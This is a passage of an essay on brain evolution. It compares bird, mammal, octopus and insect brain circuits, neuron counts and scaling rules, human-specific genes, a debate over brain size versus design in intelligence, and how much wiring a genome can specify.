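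*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control genes. Each type of cell opens up its own set of enhancers. The team trained separate neural networks for chickens, mice and humans to recognise a cell's type from the sequence of its open DNA alone. They then gave chicken DNA to the networks trained on mammals. If a network trained only on mouse DNA correctly classified a chicken sequence as coming from an astrocyte, the two species were probably using the same combination of control signals.

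Hecker and colleagues tested the networks' predictions in mouse cells by mutating, letter by letter, one enhancer that is active in the brain's immune cells. The enhancer's activity dropped mostly when they mutated letters the networks had predicted were important.

All three studies found that inhibitory neurons are largely conserved. Nearly every inhibitory type in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, but the numbers and positions of these neurons have changed. One type found mainly in a small part of the amygdala in mammals is spread throughout the chicken pallium. Another group, common in the mammalian pallium, makes up only about 6% of the chicken's inhibitory neurons.

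The excitatory neurons, which form the stations of the sensory circuit, mostly differ between species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues sequenced about 3,000 early-forming neurons from each species, then pooled them and sorted them into groups. Four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while none of the four inhibitory groups did. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) described chicken neurons that express genes typical of particular cortical layers. Rueda-Alaña's team also found some of these genes, but never in the combination that defines a cortical cell type.

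Exceptions include excitatory neurons in the chicken hippocampus, which match those in two parts of the mouse hippocampus. One type of neuron in the mesopallium matches the main neuron of the claustrum, and other mesopallial neurons resemble those in the deepest layers of the neocortex. All three teams found this last similarity, which nobody had predicted. This similarity doesn't fit Karten's scheme, because many of the deep-layer neurons send signals to the thalamus, while mesopallial neurons mostly connect within the forebrain.

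Zaremba and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that neurons in two regions of the chicken brain, the nidopallium and the hyperpallium, become more alike as the embryo develops. The regions grow from different parts of the embryo and their neurons are clearly different at first, but in adults many of them are almost indistinguishable. When the team compared matching neurons from the two regions, they found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were open. The neuron types that are most alike in the two regions were still scarce two days before hatching, so the team suspects that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the process.

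If that is right, adult neurons may resemble each other partly because they do the same work, not only because the genome specified them that way. Nobody has tested this, for example by raising chicks without input to one of the two regions.

### Where the studies disagree

Mammals make many cortical neurons through intermediate progenitors, cells that come from stem cells and divide again before becoming neurons, which increases the number of neurons. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in chicks. Zaremba and colleagues found cells that matched well, though fewer of them were dividing, and concluded that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had them. The results may differ partly because Zaremba's team looked at later embryos. Jiménez and colleagues have since found no sign of these cells in turtle embryos, so either turtles lost them or birds and mammals acquired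 them separately.

Studies also disagree about the input neurons of the ridge, which were central to Karten's case. In drafts from 2024, Hecker's team matched neurons in the entopallium to those in layer 4 of the neocortex, as Karten would expect, whereas Zaremba's team found that the input neurons looked much more like cells in the mammalian smell cortex. Zaremba's result fits embryonic development better, because both the nidopallium and the smell cortex develop from the ventral pallium. It would mean that birds adapted neurons descended from an ancient smell circuit to process sight and sound.

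Specialists disagree about whose theory the results support. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that they vindicate Luis Puelles's argument from embryos. Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought they were closer to Karten's ideas. *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes* (Zaremba, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on the chicken data, concludes that the homologies proposed from circuits are largely unsupported, but that no simple region-by-region match works either.

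The evidence favours Puelles on the ridge. Its circuit comes from a different part of the embryo than the neocortex's, forms in a different order and uses mostly different excitatory neurons. The hyperpallium is harder to judge because it comes from the same region as the neocortex. Zaremba and colleagues think its input neurons are homologous to neurons in layers 4 and 5, so at least part of its circuit may be inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concede that their methods can't definitively rule out homology in either region.

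### Features that intelligence may require

Birds can be intelligent without a six-layered cortex, so intelligence doesn't require one. This inference is fairly safe, because it needs only one clear counterexample and doesn't depend on the ancestry of the bird circuit. But it concerns only how neurons are arranged in space, and it doesn't show that layers are useless. Layers might shorten the wiring or make a very large cortex easier to grow, and no bird has a brain anywhere near the size of a human's.

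The opposite inference concerns the pattern of connections. If birds and mammals separately evolved a chain of input, combining and output neurons, some feature of that chain may be necessary for intelligence. García-Moreno compares this to pyramids, which people in Egypt and South America built independently because few other shapes would stay up.

The inference is tempting, but I think it is much weaker than the first.

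The shared pattern is very general, since almost any system that processes information has parts that receive it, combine it and send it on. Finding this pattern in two lineages is therefore weaker evidence than finding, say, the same ratio of cells or the same feedback loop. The repeated columns that Stacho and colleagues described are stronger evidence because they are more specific.

The circuit can't be sufficient for ape-like intelligence, because geckos, other lizards and turtles have similar sensory circuits in the ridge and the dorsal cortex, and few people would rank these animals with crows. It probably evolved to handle sensory information long before any bird was clever. It may not be necessary either. Some wrasses carry shellfish to a rock and smash them open against it, but wrasses are teleost fish, and later work didn't confirm an earlier proposal that the teleost pallium has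 a circuit of this kind.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the last common ancestor of birds and mammals already had several of the main divisions of the pallium, including the ridge. Both lineages also inherited the same inhibitory neurons, basal ganglia and regulatory genes. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the Rueda-Alaña study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs, so the comparison supports only partial independence. By the earlier calculation, a partly independent trial deserves much less weight than two fully independent ones.

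Inherited features raise a further problem. A comparison can only show that intelligence doesn't need something if one of the two lineages lacks it.

| Feature | Birds and mammals | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layered sheet | Only mammals have it | Not required |
| Chain of input, combining and output neurons | Both have it, probably with separate origins in the ridge | Possibly required, or just easy to build |
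| Inhibitory neuron types | Both inherited them | Nothing about whether other types would work |
| Basal ganglia | Both inherited them | Nothing about whether another arrangement would work |

Still, the bird circuit helps the argument from conserved brains, even if the teams are wrong that it evolved separately. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals had the circuit, the order of its construction and many of the genes in its neurons have since changed. This would be a case of developmental system drift, which counts against constraint. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider this possibility and think separate evolution is the simpler explanation. On either account, the plan of the circuit has been more stable, or easier to arrive at, than the means of building it, which is some evidence that the plan works well. However, this evidence is about sensory processing and only indirectly about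 intelligence.

### Octopuses and insects

Animals without backbones are a more independent test. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like creature with a simple nervous system, so octopuses inherited nothing like a pallium.

Octopuses can open jars and solve puzzles, but these feats are hard to compare with an ape's. Their relatives the cuttlefish have taken a test whose results are easier to compare. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six cuttlefish a choice between ordinary food immediately and preferred food later. The cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds for the preferred food, about as long as some large-brained vertebrates.

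In the octopus, long-term memory depends on the vertical lobe, a structure at the top of the brain. In 2008, Tal Shomrat and colleagues used a mild electric shock to train octopuses to stop attacking a red ball. In some animals they had cut the lobe's input, and in others they had stimulated it so strongly that its connections could not strengthen further. Both groups could still learn during the session, but they remembered poorly the next day.

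In the lobe, about 1.8 million fibres carry sensory information to some 25 million small cells, which pass it to far fewer output cells. This wiring is quite unlike that of a cortical column, but it resembles that of the insect mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that fruit flies need for learning about smells. There, about 50 kinds of smell signal spread to roughly 2,000 small neurons on each side of the fly's brain, and these converge on a few dozen output neurons.

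This fanning out makes learning more precise. Each small neuron in the fly receives about seven inputs, chosen more or less at random. The number of different sets of seven signals it could receive is:

50! / (7! × 43!) ≈ 100 million

With so many possibilities, hardly any two neurons get the same set, and two similar smells activate largely different neurons. When the fly gets a shock or some sugar, dopamine signals whether the outcome was bad or good and changes the output connections of the neurons that were just active. Because the wiring ensures that few of these neurons respond to other smells, the fly can learn about one smell without disturbing what it knows about the rest.

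The vertebrate cerebellum also spreads its inputs over its granule cells, which converge on far fewer Purkinje cells. Octopuses, insects and vertebrates probably evolved this arrangement separately, which makes it a better candidate for a generally useful feature than the cortical chain. But when Flavie Bidel and colleagues reconstructed part of the octopus's vertical lobe in 2023, they found that nearly 90% of its cells each receive input from just one fibre. These cells can't respond to a combination of signals as the fly's neurons do, so the same arrangement may have a different function in the octopus.

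It is also unclear how much of this bears on intelligence rather than simple learning by association. Insects can do more than associate a smell with sugar. Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for a reward. When their turn came, the watchers usually rolled the nearest ball instead, which was less work. But nobody has shown that the mushroom body's wiring makes this possible.

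### Do insects and vertebrates share a circuit for choosing actions?

The insect central complex is a group of five connected regions on the midline of the brain. It helps an insect decide where to go and what to do, much as the basal ganglia do in vertebrates. Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, list further similarities. Both consist of partly separate loops that carry sensory and motor information, and dopamine adjusts both systems. In both, related genes and the order in which neurons form help determine what each neuron becomes. Damage also has similar effects. After venom silences its central complex, an insect can't start voluntary movements, a problem that resembles Parkinson's disease.

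Fiore and colleagues argue that so many similarities point to a common origin. They suggest that the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, which lived more than 540 million years ago, already had a simple version of the circuit, though they call this speculation. If they are right, the basal ganglia are much older than vertebrates, and the case that they were conserved is even stronger.

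Amphioxus is the main problem for this idea. It is far more closely related to vertebrates than insects are, so it should have inherited the circuit too. But the basal ganglia, like most of the brain-cell families that Zhu and colleagues studied, seem to have arisen after the amphioxus lineage split off. Amphioxus could have lost an ancestral circuit, since it leads a simple life half buried in sand, but repeated loss becomes less likely as more relatives are found to lack the circuit.

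The shared genes don't settle the matter either, because insects and vertebrates could have used the same inherited genes to build separate circuits for choosing actions, as with Pax6 and the eye. An animal can't walk left and right at once, so almost any animal would benefit from a way to settle on one action.

The central complex and the basal ganglia also have different functions. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from the central complex of walking flies in 2015 and found a patch of activity that moved round a ring of neurons as the fly turned, like the needle of a compass. The activity tracked the fly's heading even in darkness. Mammals also have neurons that track heading, but the best-known ones are in the thalamus and nearby cortex, not in the basal ganglia.

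A separate origin therefore seems more likely, although insects and vertebrates probably did inherit dopamine itself from a common ancestor. Separate origins are more useful evidence about brain design, since a circuit inherited from a worm might have lasted only because it was hard to replace. If insects and vertebrates each evolved a dedicated circuit for choosing actions and used dopamine to adjust it, animals with flexible behaviour may well need a similar circuit, even if it doesn't have to look like the basal ganglia.

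## Whether brain size or brain design explains differences in intelligence

Mice and humans both have a pallium, basal ganglia, a midbrain and a cerebellum, and the main connections between these parts are much the same. People who emphasise scale object that the shared parts can't explain why humans are far more intelligent, because a feature common to two animals can't explain a difference between them. They argue that the number of neurons can explain it, because that does differ. The objection challenges the argument's fourth premise, that intelligence is one of the things the conserved parts do well.

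The objection is right about differences. But a shared feature may still be necessary for size to have any effect, as it is in car engines. The power of an ordinary four-stroke engine is:

P = ½ · p · V · n

Here V is the volume of the cylinders, n is the number of revolutions per second, and p is the average pressure on the pistons, which depends largely on the engine's design. At a pressure of a million pascals and 50 revolutions per second, a one-litre engine produces 25 kilowatts and a three-litre engine of the same design produces 75, so volume explains the entire difference. A three-litre engine whose valves never close has almost no pressure on its pistons, so it produces almost no power, and making it bigger wouldn't help.

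Brain size could explain every difference in intelligence between a lamprey, a mouse and a human even if the brain design they share is essential to intelligence in all three. So comparing animals with the same design can't show how much the design matters. Finding that out requires comparing animals with different designs or running an experiment.

The evidence for scale may even support the fourth premise. If animals become more intelligent as a part of the brain gains neurons, that part probably contributes to intelligence, so it matters which parts gained neurons.

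### How to count the neurons in a brain

For most of the last century, researchers used brain weight as a stand-in for the number of neurons. Counting neurons in thin slices and multiplying up is slow, and it goes wrong if the slices come from unusually dense or sparse areas. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that avoids the problem by turning the brain into soup. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, describe the steps:

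1. Grind up a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, dilute the mixture to a known volume and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope.
4. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and find out what fraction of the nuclei carry it.

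number of neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres × fraction with NeuN

For example, 20 millilitres with 5 million nuclei per millilitre, 40% of them carrying NeuN, would mean 40 million neurons. The method misses some kinds of neuron that lack NeuN.

### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used such counts to work out how brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N:

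M ∝ Nᵏ

Brain mass increases with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. This is because neurons get larger on average as rodent brains gain more of them, while primate neurons stay about the same size. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and contains 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey, which is much more inventive, has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain.

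Herculano-Houzel then asked what these rules predict for a brain of human size:

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion neurons | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

She concluded that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with about the expected number of neurons. The prediction fits the whole brain better than its parts, since the human cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted and the cerebellum somewhat more. The shortfall in the cortex gives little support to the view that humans owe their intelligence to an exceptional cortex. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but contains only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals.

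These counts also cast doubt on an older explanation that humans are intelligent because their brains are unusually large for their bodies. Capuchins have larger brains for their body size than gorillas, yet gorillas do better in cognitive tests.

The well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it came from the brains of only four men, which narrows the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. A second study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure and stressed the difficulty of studying human brains after death.

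This dispute matters little for the comparison with other animals. The women's brains weighed 1,291 grams on average. At that weight, the 2009 rules predict about 81 billion neurons for a primate and 11 billion for a rodent, so even the lower count is much closer to the primate prediction.

Later data have narrowed the gap between primates and other mammals, though. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) report that brain mass scales with the number of neurons to the power of 1.13 in primates and 1.29 in a broad range of other mammals. A brain with ten times the neurons would therefore be about 13 times as heavy in primates and about 20 times as heavy in the others.

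### Whales, birds and reptiles

Whales used to be the best counterexample to the idea that neuron number explains intelligence. Earlier studies counted cells in slices and put the cortex of a minke whale at 12.8 billion neurons and that of a pilot whale at more than 37 billion, over twice the human figure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the soup method on half of one minke whale's brain and doubled the result, which gave only 3.2 billion neurons for a cortex weighing about two kilograms. One animal can't settle the number for pilot whales, but the new count cast enough doubt on the old ones that Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, withdrew an argument based on them.

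The same whale has 57 billion neurons in its whole brain, not far below the 67 billion in the five women, but 54 billion of them are in the cerebellum. Anyone who thinks more neurons mean more intelligence therefore has to specify which neurons, and the usual answer is those in the pallium. That may be correct, but it is a claim about design, because it means a neuron's contribution depends on where it is and what it connects to.

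Birds fit the usual answer well. For *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and parrots and crows had an especially large share of them in the pallium. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons in the pallium of parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in that of songbirds. The parrot with the most has about as many there as a minke whale has in its cortex, while a capuchin has 1.1 billion. These counts would help to explain how crows can match apes in some tests with such small brains.

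Kverková and colleagues combined new and published counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals had about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass would have. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile had 83 million, about half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than five grams. The increase was very uneven:

| Part of the brain | Birds, compared with reptiles of equal body mass | Mammals, compared in the same way |
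|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 45 times as many neurons | 69 times as many |
| Telencephalon | 17 times | 9 times |
| Everything else | 9 times | 4 times |

If size explains why birds and mammals are more intelligent than most reptiles, the cerebellum and the telencephalon are the parts most likely to be responsible. That gives the fourth premise some support, but conservation is harder to demonstrate in these parts. The lamprey has only a rudimentary cerebellum, and the pallium, which makes up most of the telencephalon, is the region that was rearranged most during evolution. The midbrain and hindbrain, whose conservation is easiest to demonstrate, gained the fewest neurons. The basal ganglia might be an exception, but the survey doesn't give separate figures for them.

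Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes in the relationship between neuron number and body size over more than 300 million years. These happened in the ancestors of birds, of mammals, of primates, and of a large group of land birds that includes parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks. Otherwise, growth within a lineage mostly followed a fixed rule. The team had too few neuron counts from fish and amphibians to include them, so the survey can't show whether the same is true from lampreys to humans.

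### How well neuron number predicts intelligence

The best direct evidence comes from birds in the wild. *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (2022) used estimates of neuron numbers for 111 species and found that those with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to invent new ways of behaving. Caspar and colleagues know of no other study of neuron number and cognition that both relied on actual counts and allowed for how closely the species are related. The 2022 study measured innovation in feeding, so its findings may not apply to other abilities.

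Pigeons and ravens share the general bird brain design, but a raven has about 17 times as many neurons in its pallium. Pigeons can still learn some of the abstract tasks that crows and apes can. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes researchers who compared pigeons, crows and apes and suggested that the extra neurons may make learning faster and more flexible. If so, size would improve an ability that the design already provides.

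Caspar and colleagues think neuron number matters but is a "noisy" guide to cognition. Body mass alone accounts for around 80% of the variation in the number of neurons in the telencephalon in mammals, and around 90% in primates. Large animals may need more neurons just to run a larger body. Caspar and colleagues also point out that some small-brained fish do about as well as large-brained mammals on certain tests.

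If more neurons alone made animals more intelligent, we would expect members of the same species with more neurons to be more intelligent too. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. Relative brain weight differed by more than 15% between the two groups, with a matching difference in the number of neurons, and earlier tests had shown several differences in cognition. But a study of laboratory mice found no such link, and the evidence in humans points to a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

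In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Robert Barton and Louise Barrett make the more basic objection that researchers should not treat the neocortex or the bird pallium as a general-purpose computer whose power depends on its number of neurons. They think researchers wrongly separate thinking from perception, movement and emotion, and so credit one region with work that involves the whole brain. The huge increase in cerebellar neurons gives this objection some support.

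### Changes of design that came with size

The rule by which a brain grows is part of its design, though advocates of scale sometimes write as if evolution only had to enlarge a finished design. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, primate neurons didn't get larger as the cortex gained more of them, although primates didn't start with unusually dense brains. This change probably didn't make small primates more intelligent, but it allowed a brain to hold many neurons without becoming impractically large. By Herculano-Houzel's calculation, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms.

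Parrots evolved different brain proportions as well. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with about 1 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. They also have an enlarged nucleus, SpM, in the pathway connecting the two regions.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is the region people most often credit with human planning and reasoning.

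Anatomists disagree about whether primates evolved new prefrontal areas. In 1995 the neuroscientist Todd Preuss argued that rats have no counterpart of the upper outer part of the primate prefrontal cortex, which has a distinct layer 4. Many anatomists agree, but others match it to parts of the rat's frontal cortex because their connections are similar. If Preuss is right, a human brain differs from a mouse brain in more than size.

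The other question is whether this region then grew more in humans than in other primates. In *Beyond Cortex*, Chin, Chang and Holmes (2022) reproduce a map in which some association areas, which combine information from several senses, are around 30 times as large in humans as in macaques, while early sensory areas grew far less. They think it is still unresolved whether the same would happen in any primate brain that got bigger. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that Mariana Gabi and colleagues found no increase in the prefrontal region's share of neurons during human evolution. The evidence for new design in the prefrontal cortex is therefore better for primates generally than for humans specifically.

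The cells and their connections changed too. Human cortical neurons have thicker branches and more spines, the tiny knobs where they receive signals. *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes in the neural basis* cites a comparison that found three times as many inhibitory neurons in the human cortex as in the mouse cortex, and a tenfold expansion of the network connecting them to one another. Nobody has shown how much these differences contribute to intelligence.

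### What human-specific genes do

Some genes that affect the developing cortex arose by duplication after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Researchers can put these genes into other animals, which makes them good evidence on whether brain size or brain design explains differences in intelligence. The best studied are ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C.

ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. In the mouse cortex, it increases the number of basal progenitors, cells that divide to produce neurons. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. Lei Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with the gene had a larger neocortex as adults and a more flexible memory. The mouse experiment is close to a direct test of whether scale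 improves intelligence, since the gene mainly adds neurons to an existing design.

NOTCH2NL also affects the number of neurons. It strengthens a signal that keeps progenitor cells dividing, so they produce more cells before they turn into neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes experiments in which extra NOTCH2NL in the mouse cortex or in human cells increased the number of progenitors, and disabling two of the NOTCH2NL genes in human organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells) made the cells become neurons too early. NOTCH2NL may need other genes to have this effect. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* links the number of progenitors to one of the NOTCH2NL genes acting together with its neighbour NBPF14.

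SRGAP2C, by contrast, changes connections. It appeared about 2.4 million years ago and makes a shortened protein that interferes with the original gene's protein. As a result, synapses, the contacts between neurons, mature more slowly and become more numerous. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues found that neurons in mice with SRGAP2C received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and that the mice were better at learning to tell touch signals apart. The mice learned better without a larger cortex, which is direct evidence that wiring can matter apart from size, although the task was simple. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* extends the work to monkeys.

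None of these genes explains human intelligence by itself, and the term "human-specific" can mislead. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* concludes that the NOTCH2NL family probably expanded separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, so extra copies alone don't set humans apart, though the particular copies humans have might.

### The exchange between Cannell and Ruthenis

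Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a bold case for the importance of brain size in a 2015 essay that described the brain as a universal learning machine. In his view, the genome specifies a fairly simple layout and set of learning rules, and the brain acquires nearly all its specific abilities from experience. Vertebrates share a core built around the basal ganglia, and large-brained mammals mainly enlarged two general-purpose additions, the neocortex and the cerebellum.

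One objection is that the same patch of cortex does the same job in nearly everyone, which looks like inherited specialisation. Cannell replies that the visual area processes vision because signals from the eyes arrive there. He doesn't claim that the whole brain is a universal learner, and he attributes a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth to innate circuits in the brainstem.

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, debated this with Cannell online after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Ruthenis was willing to grant that the brain's layout and learning rules are simple, but he was concerned with what such a system learns. A person who understands addition has learned a procedure rather than memorised every possible sum, and some learning systems may be able to learn kinds of procedure that others can't. If so, size would help only once a lineage had a design that could learn to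 reason in general. He asked Cannell which animal group's brain design evolution had to reach before enlargement could produce general intelligence, and suggested mammals as a candidate.

Cannell answered "Not really". He argued that a similar universal brain design, probably no more complex than a heart or a good eye, had evolved in many lineages, including primates, whales, elephants, some birds and octopuses. He thought language appeared first in humans because their lineage was the first to have enough spare learning capacity. He put that capacity at roughly 10²⁵ operations over a lifetime, about what it takes to train a large AI model, and regarded the success of AI systems at that scale as the best confirmation of his view.

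This doesn't quite answer the question, because even if several lineages reached the same design, each still had to reach it, and enlarging whatever came before might have achieved little. Cannell's actual dispute is over how hard the design was for evolution to find. The evidence from the lineages he lists is also mixed. Crows and parrots support his argument, since they have many pallial neurons and do well in cognitive tests. The octopus's memory circuits resemble a vertebrate's only loosely. The minke whale turned out to have few cortical neurons for its size, though Cannell prefers to measure synaptic capacity, and a whale's larger neurons may have more synapses.

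It helps to ask what each possible answer to Ruthenis would mean for the argument from conserved brains:

| Last design change necessary before scaling could work | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The first vertebrates | The shared plan is enough, and a sufficiently large lamprey-like brain could be intelligent |
| Mammals, and birds separately | The shared plan is at most a foundation, and the rearranged pallium is essential |
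| Primates | Dense packing or new prefrontal areas are essential, and crows must have found an alternative |
| Humans | Small late changes, such as those from SRGAP2C, allowed something that apes can't reach by growing |

The second row best fits the evidence on flexible problem-solving in crows and apes, but the fit is weak. Birds and mammals differ from reptiles in both brain design and number of neurons, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

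### What would settle it

One test would be to keep enlarging a brain without changing its design. If researchers could give mice two, four and eight times as many cortical neurons, Cannell's view predicts continued gains in intelligence, provided the mice had enough energy, time and experience to use the extra neurons. Under Ruthenis's view, the gains could level off until something in the design changed. The ARHGAP11B mice are only a small first step in such a series.

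Another test is to compare animals that have the same number of neurons but different brain designs. If number is what matters, a parrot and a monkey with the same number of pallial neurons should perform about equally well across a wide range of tasks. If one consistently did better, after allowing for differences in senses and bodies, that would be evidence that design matters.

A third question is why most lineages never evolved large brains. Kverková and colleagues suggest that neurons use too much energy for cold-blooded animals, and that warm-bloodedness made larger numbers possible. This fits Cannell's view, because the obstacle would be energy and not brain design. But Caspar and colleagues point to fossils of carnivorous dinosaurs that were probably warm-blooded and still kept small brains of an ancestral shape for about 150 million years. Either these dinosaurs had little use for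 more neurons, or energy wasn't the only obstacle.

The answer affects whether we should expect capability to rise smoothly with scale. If one design is enough, larger versions should be steadily better, although success on some tasks can still appear to rise suddenly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An animal that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61%. Herculano-Houzel similarly suggests that added neurons could produce apparent "jumps" in intelligence during evolution without any new kind of brain.

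If Ruthenis is right, some jumps are real. Ability would rise slowly with size under one design and faster under the next, so measurements taken before the change would poorly predict what came after it. The four shifts in neuron number don't show that this happened, because nobody has measured whether each neuron also became more useful.

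## How much brain design a genome can specify

Cannell thinks the brain's inherited design is fairly simple, and Ruthenis was willing to grant this. The size of the genome suggests that the design has to be simple, because animals inherit it mainly through DNA, which can hold only a limited amount of information.

### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, and it takes two bits to pick one of four:

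3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

In the Marblestone interview, Patel gave the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, which is about right for a text file that uses one byte per letter.

Now suppose the genome listed the brain's connections one by one. For each synapse it would have to identify the target neuron, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, multiplied this by 10¹⁴ synapses:

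10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each synapse is. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* gives 280 terabytes for the cortex alone, or 400,000 times the genome's capacity.

The inputs are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand for the genome to hold a list. The gap is even wider because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

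A small enough animal's genome has room to specify every connection in its nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection would take 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000. Its genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

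Zador suspects that the limit is useful, because it forces evolution to produce general wiring rules instead of specifying details. He points out that genomes can get much bigger, as in the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, because most of the extra DNA in such genomes consists of repeated sequences, and a human genome 40 times as long would still be about 15,000 times too small for the list.

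### What a short rule can specify

A genome can specify connections without listing each one if they follow a pattern, such as "every neuron of type A connects to every neuron of type B within a tenth of a millimetre". If the brain has 1,024 cell types, naming each of the two types takes 10 bits, and giving the distance on a scale of 1,024 steps takes another 10, so the whole rule takes 30 bits.

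If a million neurons of type A each have 500 neurons of type B within reach, those 30 bits specify 500 million connections. Listing the same connections at 37 bits each would take 2.3 gigabytes, about three times the size of the whole genome. A rule for every possible pair of types, roughly a million rules, would need only about 1.3 megabytes at 10 bits each.

This saving means the rule can't pick out one particular neuron of type B from the 500 within reach. That choice has to come from learning or chance, and the rule can't store anything that depends on it.

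The 30 bits are also an undercount, because they only work if cells can recognise each other's type and stop growing at the right distance. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction*, a 2023 paper in the philosophy of biology, argues that genomes "encode" only metaphorically, since a gene reliably leads to its protein only inside a cell that supplies the right conditions. An egg cell provides a good deal that the bit count leaves out, though nobody has suggested that this includes 460 terabytes of wiring instructions.

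The cortex seems to suit this kind of compression. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review detailed reconstructions of mouse and human cortex. Two neurons whose branches come close together don't necessarily connect, and whether they do depends heavily on their types. The same patterns also recur across areas of cortex. To show how much this could save, the team imagined a cortex with 10 areas, 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type in each area. Their stated numbers give these totals (the ones printed in the paper are higher):

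| What the genome specifies | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every possible connection between two neurons | 100 million |
| The kind of connection between every two cell types, for every pair of areas | 20,000 |
| Four reusable wiring patterns, and which pattern each pair of areas follows | 1,000 |

The last two totals don't depend on the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons of each type instead of 100, the genome would need no more information about wiring. This fits Marblestone's remark that a bigger cortex could come from relatively few genetic changes.

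A description this short can even include a learning rule. Granier and colleagues used a simple evolutionary search to find the wiring between two types of model neuron that learned best to sort points into three classes. The search found a circuit that carries out backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in an artificial network. In a larger network, the circuit reached 96% accuracy. But the researchers had made the search much easier by fixing the behaviour of the neurons, the available kinds of connection and the order of the areas in advance.

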